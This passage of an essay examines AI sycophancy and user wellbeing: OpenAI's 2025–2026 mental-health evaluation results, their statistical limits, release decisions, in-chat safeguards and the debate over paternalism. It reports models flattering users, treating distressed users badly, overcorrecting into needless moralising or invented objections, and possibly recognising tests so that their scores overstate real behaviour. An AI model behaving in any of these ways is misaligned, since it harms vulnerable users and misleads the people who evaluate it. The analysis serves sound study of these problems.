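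In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, "not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The reply is warm and takes the feeling seriously without encouraging the user to withdraw from other people. Examples like this change what a model learns during supervised fine-tuning. In the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy had appeared by that stage, so a developer who only lowered the weight on approval would not address this source of it.

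The method reduces a developer's reliance on approval, but it usually evaluates each reply in isolation, so it can miss harm that builds up over weeks. Denton and colleagues identify this weakness in training on written principles generally.

Training against sycophancy can also go too far. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. If a grader rewards any objection, a model could also learn to add a token reservation to lavish praise or invent a flaw in sound work. A good test therefore includes users who are right and counts needless objections as errors.

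### Reading the October 2025 results

OpenAI measured its autumn 2025 changes in three ways. An automated grader checked how often the model met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations. The company also estimated how much less often the model responded badly in real use, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's responses with GPT-4o's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* dates the two versions of GPT-5 to 15 August and 3 October.

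| Subject | Met the standard in tests, August to October | Fall in bad responses in real use since August | Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 80% | 42% |

The August model was already far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, yet it met the standard for emotional reliance only half the time. A model with a low sycophancy score can still treat people who are ill or becoming dependent badly, so this needs separate tests.

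The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. When a developer chooses cases because existing models failed them, a new model will tend to do better even if it is no better overall, since some of the earlier failures were due to chance. The clinicians found smaller gains, although they used an older model for comparison. The standard for judging responses is also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of them. Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

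Outside researchers confirmed that GPT-5 had improved but found gaps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the October 2025 comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, GPT-5 tailored its advice to the user's condition instead of just suggesting a crisis line, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

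OpenAI says its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the danger is often explicit. This is compatible with the psychiatrists' finding, which concerned patterns that emerge only over many exchanges.

Independent comparisons of several companies' models have produced less encouraging results. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still favoured the user's initial leaning. Progress also differs between companies. Jain and colleagues found that adding memory profiles made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

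### Long conversations and the decision to release

Testing a single reply can't show how a model behaves after hours of conversation. In November 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on very long conversations in which earlier models had behaved badly. Its 2026 tests simulate a user who reacts to each reply, so the conversation can develop in different directions, and a grader checks every message from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the following results for two models used in ChatGPT that summer.

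| Share of messages that met OpenAI's policies | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this decline in performance statistically significant, unlike the other two. It released the model and reported that an online experiment had shown no increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It also said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

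This decision had a better basis than the one to release HH, because the online experiment looked for bad responses and not just for what users liked. The simulations were also deliberately difficult, so the model would have failed far less often in ordinary use. But online tests are poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages, or about 50 in every 100,000, contained signs of suicidal thoughts. If a model's rate of bad responses to those messages rose from 2% to 6%, the expected number per 100,000 messages would rise from one to three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An online experiment would have to cover many millions of messages before its results could outweigh a clear warning from a simulation.

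OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released four weeks later, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Astra also improved on separate tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or give needlessly judgemental warnings, so the gains do not seem to come from making the model harsher.

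Anthropic's results have also been uneven. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled user wellbeing about as well as its earlier models overall, but had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. This is quick, but a prompt protects only the product that uses it, and OpenAI found with GPT-4o that prompts have less effect than further training. Claude Opus 5, released in July, performed about as well on wellbeing as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Because a newer model is not necessarily safer for vulnerable users, Anderson and colleagues want developers to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update.

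Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning contained signs of this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks did not involve flattery, and a model that suspects a test may not act differently. But if a model behaved better when it suspected a test, its wellbeing scores would overstate how well it treats real users.

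### Protection while people are chatting

Some safeguards act during a conversation and don't depend on what the model has learned. For example, ChatGPT now suggests a break in long sessions. OpenAI announced these reminders in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses* but didn't report whether people then stopped. Allcott and colleagues found that time limits reduced social media use, but a reminder is much easier to dismiss than a time limit, especially for someone already struggling to stop.

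ChatGPT also checks for signs of distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which had the lowest sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 tests. Parental controls followed that September, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Parental controls and trusted contacts bring in other people, which a model's reply can only recommend. They also depend on the system detecting distress, and a system that catches most people in danger will flag some who are not.

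Because distress may become clear only over several conversations, OpenAI developed "safety summaries" that carry relevant information from one to the next. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. This kind of protection therefore doesn't seem to reduce approval much, but a company that chose features by approval alone would have no reason to add it. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they might not show that someone was becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

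Personality settings give users some control. After withdrawing the HH update, OpenAI argued that one default could not suit 500 million people, and it now offers styles such as "candid" and "friendly". Users who want franker answers can choose a different style, but a person who mistakes flattery for good judgement has no reason to change the setting.

Anderson and colleagues propose a choice of roles instead. A "concierge" would do what the user asked, a "collaborator" would think the problem through with them, and a "coach" would challenge them when it mattered. The coach would briefly explain its objections by referring to the user's goals, and the user could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty about weak evidence, and slow the conversation down when it found any. The researchers doubt that a new interface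 would be enough without new training, because the underlying model would still tend to please the user.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI has kept the 2025 promises that are easiest to check from outside. The most important one, to stop a launch over a behaviour problem, is the hardest to verify because the public never sees a blocked model.

| Promise | Record since |
|---|---|
| Train models to be less sycophantic | Kept with GPT-5, by OpenAI's measurements |
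| Test for sycophancy before release | GPT-5's system card gives results; the contents page of the August 2026 card lists no such test |
| Block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results are good | Unverifiable from outside; in August 2026 OpenAI released a model that had done worse on self-harm in simulations |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of its rewards |
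| Make emotional reliance a standard safety test | Kept in the August and September 2026 cards |
| Announce updates and their limitations | Largely kept; the August 2026 card disclosed its own poor results |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept |

OpenAI may still run a sycophancy test privately, but outsiders can't compare one model with the next unless the results are published. Its disclosure of updates has improved more clearly. In April 2025 it planned no announcement for HH, whereas *Deployment safety*, its web page of safety documents, has separate entries for minor updates such as the October 2026 versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The promise of an opt-in "alpha" phase is hard to break because OpenAI said only that it planned one "in some cases".

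### Who decides what is good for a user?

The two 2026 papers agree that developers should aim for long-term wellbeing, but differ in scope. Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, and add a wellbeing mode for personal advice. Denton and colleagues want all training to account for long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. Their examples include a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. The case for the wider target is reasonable, because the specialists could have been pleased with the help each time even while losing expertise. But the wider target is much harder to turn into a reward, because a developer would have to decide how much lost skill to accept for a given saving of time.

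Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what wellbeing is. Some emphasise pleasure or satisfaction, while others follow Aristotle and emphasise a life of worthwhile activity. Anderson and colleagues avoid choosing between these views, but a developer who trains on a wellbeing score has to choose. Someone who gives up a job they love to care for a dying parent might report lower satisfaction for a year and still believe they did the right thing. A model trained on satisfaction scores could learn to talk people out of that choice.

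Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of wellbeing vary between people and cultures. They want developers to state whose wellbeing they are trying to improve, over what period, by which values, and who would be worse off as a result. This would let people debate those choices, though a company would still make the final decision for hundreds of millions of users.

This draws the charge of paternalism, because a chatbot would override what adults want for their own supposed good. Anderson and colleagues respond that users would choose the mode, be able to switch it off and see the reasons for any objection the chatbot raised. They also point out that current training already favours one idea of what users need by rewarding immediate approval. That is a good argument against treating today's chatbots as the natural default. But users would find it harder to dispute a model's prediction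 of what they will regret next year than to tell whether they like a reply.

Making the mode optional answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic, but limits the benefit, because people who mistake flattery for frank advice would see no need for it. Turning it on for everyone would reach them, but would be paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues would also add limits on harm to other people, and users presumably could not waive those limits.

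Developers don't need to settle the dispute, or have a theory of the good life, to stop a model from praising someone for abandoning their medication or telling them that a delusion is true. The case for going further depends on whether a wellbeing mode would work, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their wellbeing didn't improve as a result. A company could test a wellbeing mode by recruiting volunteers, giving it to a random half of them at first, and asking both halves about their lives several months later.
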